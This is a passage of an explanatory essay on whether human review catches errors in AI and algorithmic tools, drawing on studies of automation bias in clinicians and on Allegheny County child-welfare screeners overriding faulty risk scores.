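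In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

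| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also rejected about one in five correct suggestions, so it is realistic for the calculation above to assume that clinicians replace some correct outputs.

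The size of the effect is harder to apply to a hospital. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right unaided. A hospital would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures describe how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

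An eye-tracking study suggests part of the reason. When AI wrongly indicated that a mammogram was clear, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists were less likely to look at the cancer, and looked for less time when they did. If the suggestion changes where radiologists look, their review is no longer independent of the AI, however conscientious they are.

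*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

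Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model's lowered it by 11.3 points, to under 62%. The Hospitalist reports that most of the fall came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. The clinicians answered an online survey and had a median age of 34, so older doctors at the bedside might have done better. But those surveyed had everything they needed to reach their own diagnosis.

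Doctors also accept errors in text. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained serious errors. One draft missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Another attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

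The 60% in the sum above is therefore not pessimistic for drafts like these. In daily work, however, doctors reject or ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Low use limits the harm but does not show that the doctors spotted the faulty drafts, since they may have preferred their own wording.

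### When doctors and AI did better together

In other trials, AI advice improved doctors' decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with its step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%.

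Access to good advice does not guarantee a benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to a language model. Those doctors' diagnostic reasoning was not significantly better than that of the other half, who had only conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. The doctors with access could have gained by deferring to it more. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, though the combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI alone.

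The helpful and harmful cases differed mainly in the quality of the advice. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the same clinicians did better with the standard model and worse with the biased one. If those effects held in practice, a hospital would lose more than it gained once the biased model's behaviour affected about one case in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). So the benefit of a clinician working with AI depends largely on how reliable the tool is, which the clinician cannot judge from single cases.

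*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, is more reassuring about whether doctors copy AI suggestions. It compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used an AI chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the two apart. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors had not adopted the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written. These doctors also saw and questioned each patient themselves, while a doctor approving a drafted message may have only the draft and the patient's few lines.

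### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, draws a broader conclusion about government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and found that they assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask. Although the policies are meant to protect people, they also make it easier to use faulty or controversial algorithms on them. Because a person is supposed to check each decision, an agency can adopt such an algorithm without fixing it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm.

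Green's argument applies to medicine too, though less closely. A doctor usually has more training than a benefits caseworker and can often order another test, and some errors become obvious when the patient gets worse. But the FDA exemption fits the pattern Green describes, because the promise of human review helps the software reach the market without the agency's review.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the reviews in these experiments were poor and that hospitals could organise better ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites work listing four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the case, self-control, and the right intentions. Sign-off rules give clinicians only the first of these. To supply the rest, people usually propose better interfaces, training, more time, and having clinicians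 decide before they see the AI's advice.

### Would explanations help?

Most proposals for better interfaces involve explanations, and FDA's guidance also relies on them. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations by showing half of their clinicians images of which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, these images highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the patient's condition. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction, but "this was surprisingly not the case," Jabbour told The Hospitalist. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. For the neurosurgeons, adding explanations to the predictions raised accuracy only from 87.7% to 88.5%, which was not significant either.

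Spitzer and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct a model's errors. The table's last column gives the share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted, shown as a range where the share depended on whether the accompanying explanation was right.

| What the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
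|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the top one | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The figures do not support that explanation of the benefit. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They may have done better because the model was right slightly more often, or because the reasoning persuaded them to accept correct diagnoses. Accepting more correct diagnoses is valuable, but it does not make radiologists better at catching errors. The researchers also found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they kept only the cases in which the model was either right in all three formats or wrong in all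 three.

The most surprising result is that radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice. A list of alternatives is supposed to keep a doctor from settling on an answer too early, and FDA's guidance treats a list of options as supporting a doctor's judgement without directing it. The comparison rests on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the cases differed between formats, so it justifies further tests but not a ban on lists.

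According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Reviewers could use the probabilities to focus on doubtful cases, but only if the figures are accurate for the hospital's own patients, which someone would have to test.

### Training, time and deciding first

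Training alone does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations without errors and gave the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

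In one trial, doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 points. Every doctor had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. But a hospital that ticks "staff trained" on an impact assessment should not assume that its staff will catch errors.

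Training may still be worthwhile because it seems to help doctors use good advice. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gave similar training to 60 doctors in Pakistan, and those with access to a language model then did better than those without. The inference depends on comparing this trial with Goh and colleagues' result, and the comparison is loose because the doctors worked in different countries and the studies used different cases.

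Clinicians probably need enough time to review an AI system's suggestions well, but time alone is not sufficient. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers work to a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI output more when it is harder to check. It also finds that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong outputs. But the doctors in the flawed-advice trial had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and still missed many errors.

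Giving doctors more time to review drafts also removes much of the reason to buy the tool. A drafted message saves work only if the doctor can check it faster than write it. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). A hospital's business case probably counts the same minutes twice if it assumes both time savings and careful review.

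Having clinicians decide before they see the advice is the most promising of these proposals because it addresses the problem found in the eye-tracking study. A radiologist who has already searched the whole image has not let the AI choose where to look. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan and then saw AI advice before giving their final answer. They were willing to change their plans, and their answers improved. But the trial tested only whether doctors take good advice, so the most important evidence, whether they resist bad advice, is still missing. The method also requires a full human decision for every case. That may be acceptable for a cancer diagnosis, but it makes no sense for a drafted message, because the doctor would have to write the reply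 before seeing the draft.

### Testing the reviewers

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than treat human oversight as the main safeguard. The public would review and approve that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm.

A hospital could test how well staff catch an AI tool's errors without access to the tool's internals. It could plant known errors among the outputs that staff review in a training system, as the researchers did with the 18 drafted messages, and count how many staff miss. Twenty doctors reviewing four planted errors each would give 80 chances to catch one, enough to distinguish a team that misses a quarter of the errors from one that misses three quarters, but not to rank individual doctors. The hospital would have to repeat the test in busy conditions, because staff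 who expect planted errors look harder for them.

The result would also show how well sign-off protects against a particular tool's errors. If staff catch most errors, the hospital can rely on sign-off for that task. If they miss most of them, as the primary care doctors did, the hospital has to rely instead on the tool's own measured error rate or on limits to how it uses the tool. Results can differ greatly between workplaces. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, for example, did override many wrong risk scores.

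## Child-welfare staff who overrode wrong risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For roughly the first year and a half, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff could not inspect the model, yet they often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. This is probably the best available evidence that frontline users can correct for faults they cannot see.

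### From phone call to score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. The county can decide whether to investigate the others, which are mostly reports of neglect and made up 85% of the reports studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). For each of these discretionary reports, a call screener talks to the caller, looks up the people involved in the county's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision.

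The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the screener a number from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. It calculates this from county records, including earlier reports about the family and contact with courts and jails. Race is not an input. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024), the score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it more loosely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Removal and harm can differ, because removal also depends on what an investigator notices and what a judge decides.

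In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more marked the report for mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Under the rules the department described in 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 produces a "high-risk" message instead of a number, and investigation becomes the default. A score of 1 to 12 makes closing the report the default if every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override both defaults. Investigators never see the score.

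### Decisions on wrong scores

Some database queries feeding the tool wrongly returned zero, so it scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist. Information about a family also changed as a case developed, which caused some smaller differences in scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score that staff had seen with the score that the model should have given. The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, after excluding those on which staff had no choice.

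Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the exceptions created a natural experiment. Suppose the screen showed 13 for two families whose correct scores were 13 and 18. If screeners only followed the displayed score, they would investigate both kinds of family equally often. The table shows what happened to reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Reports that staff investigated | Investigations that led to services |
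|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff investigated the underrated families about twice as often. The last column is a useful check because the investigators who decided whether a family needed services had not seen any score. Among reports that should have been mandatory investigations, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

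Staff seem to have been worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 45% of reports overall. Some of these families may have warranted a visit anyway, since showing an 18 instead of a correct 17 is a small error. But below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated scores.

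Staff took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of reports with a correct score in the mandatory range, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed the same.

De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed past decisions and could not vary the conditions, so they could not establish why staff did so well. A screener may have concluded that a score was wrong, or may have already formed a view from the call and the records and given the score little weight. The child benefits either way, but only a screener who recognises an error can report it. Staff apparently corrected many individual decisions without discovering that the tool was broken. The fault affected scores until December 2017, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

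### What screeners knew about the families

The most convincing explanation is that screeners had other information about each case. They had spoken to the caller, and they could open the records that the tool was misreading. The fault had corrupted the tool's inputs but not the records themselves.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed nine screeners and two supervisors at work and interviewed them and two more supervisors. One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's record. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the tool did not account for, and staff chose to investigate. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports",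 in which separated parents repeatedly report each other, which raises the score.

Screeners also looked at the evidence before they saw the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that they made their recommendation before seeing the score, but Kawakami and colleagues describe the recommendation as coming afterward. Either way, the process resembles the proposal that doctors should decide before seeing AI advice.

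Experience from before the tool probably helped too, since some staff during the faulty period had learned to judge reports from the raw records alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. This is a reason to test whether newer staff miss more errors, though it does not prove that they do. Of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed, four had never done the job without the tool.

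The third condition was the authority to disagree. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors closed 21% of the cases marked as mandatory investigations, counted by child. But some staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team reviewed how often they overrode the tool, and that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement as a result. An override also required a written explanation. Staff who criticised a score often got no reply or were told why the score was right, and some had stopped sending criticism. A deployer that treats overrides as disobedience loses an easy way to learn about faults. If somebody had looked for patterns in the explanations from 2016 and 2017, they might have found the data fault sooner.

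### Guessing how the model worked

Allegheny County publishes technical documents about the tool, but it told screeners little about the model because its designers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The concern was reasonable, since one person told Kawakami and colleagues that they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when these might unfairly raise the score.

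Staff investigated the model themselves instead. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising results, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Several of their conclusions were right, for example that earlier reports and younger children raised the score. Others were wrong:

- Staff believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. This was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it.
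- One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then watched the score rise after adding new ones.
- A supervisor thought that receiving public assistance still counted against a family, although the county had removed those records from the model in 2018.

These mistakes matter because staff used their theories to decide whether a score was "too high" or "too low". A screener who wrongly believes that the tool ignores the allegations may discount a score that already reflects them. But staff could know that a father was in jail without understanding the model. Their knowledge of the family was more reliable than their knowledge of the tool, and the county could have improved their understanding of the tool by giving them a short list of its inputs.

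### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff made the tool's results more equal or less equal. They compared actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and closing the rest. The county later sent them better data. The table shows the revised results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

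| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Staff narrowed the gap the tool alone would have produced, but the remaining gap was almost the same as before the tool existed. So these figures are better evidence against automating the decision than for the claim that the tool made staff fairer.

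Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work unsupervised. They compared reports from before and after its introduction, over a longer period and with adjustments for differences between reports. The racial gap in investigations fell by about 3 percentage points, from 11, mainly among the highest-scoring reports. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, and the result holds only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time. The two findings are compatible, because the tool may have made staff more consistent about the highest scores while staff prevented the much larger gap that would have come from following it in every case.

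A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were better, because the need for help may differ between groups. Cheng and colleagues also tried to compare accuracy, measured by later removals and repeat reports. At first the tool alone seemed more accurate, at 51.0% against 46.5% for staff. With the revised data, staff seemed more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4% for the tool, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion.

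### Similar tools in Colorado

A randomised trial in Colorado gives better evidence that staff and a score can complement each other. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a similar tool from the same developers in a county where teams of about five workers decide which families to investigate. The teams could consult the score for a random selection of families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

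The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score made them pay more attention to things it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. Unlike the screeners in Allegheny, these workers knew what went into the score. However, the trial tested only whether a working tool helps, so it does not show whether staff would notice a broken one.

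Staff can also override a score without having found an error in it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas, another Colorado county. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and considered only very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the tool put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Those reasons are often good, but caseworkers could give them just as easily when the score was correct. Human judgement also had faults before Allegheny introduced its tool. The county's screeners had investigated almost half of the reports that the tool later rated lowest-risk, and closed a quarter of those it rated highest-risk.

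### Faults that no single case reveals

Screeners could catch errors about individual families because a fact about the family contradicted the score. A slight bias leaves no such contradiction, because each wrong flag looks like an ordinary high score. Suppose the tool wrongly marks an extra 2 in every 100 reports about Black children as mandatory investigations. A screener who handles 500 reports a year, half of them about Black children, would see five extra flags. If the tool normally flags about a third of these reports, chance alone would move the yearly number by about seven either way. Across the county's roughly 8,000 discretionary reports a year, the same bias would affect about 80 families.

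Finding such a bias requires comparing scores with outcomes over thousands of cases, which screeners are badly placed to do. Before the tool was introduced, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they did not learn what happened to families whose cases they had closed or recommended for investigation. If that is still true, screeners can't compare the scores they see with outcomes, and investigators, who see the outcomes, don't see the scores. The county's analysts have both, but the reversal in Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures shows that the answer can depend heavily on how analysts clean the data.

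Screeners would also struggle to catch an error in the county's records. If a database wrongly listed an arrest, the tool and the screener would both rely on it, so checking the records would seem to confirm the score. Only a source outside the records, such as the caller or a relative, could correct the error.

Many frontline users have less information than the screeners did. An officer who checks a facial recognition match may have only two photographs, and a doctor who approves a drafted reply may have only the draft and a short message from the patient. More information does not guarantee good judgment, since clinicians in experiments followed wrong advice even when they had the whole case in front of them. A caseworker in the benefits office who sees only the fraud score and the claim form could do little more than agree with the score or guess. A caseworker who can also phone the claimant,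 check an employer's records and close the case without being reprimanded would be in much the same position as Allegheny's screeners.
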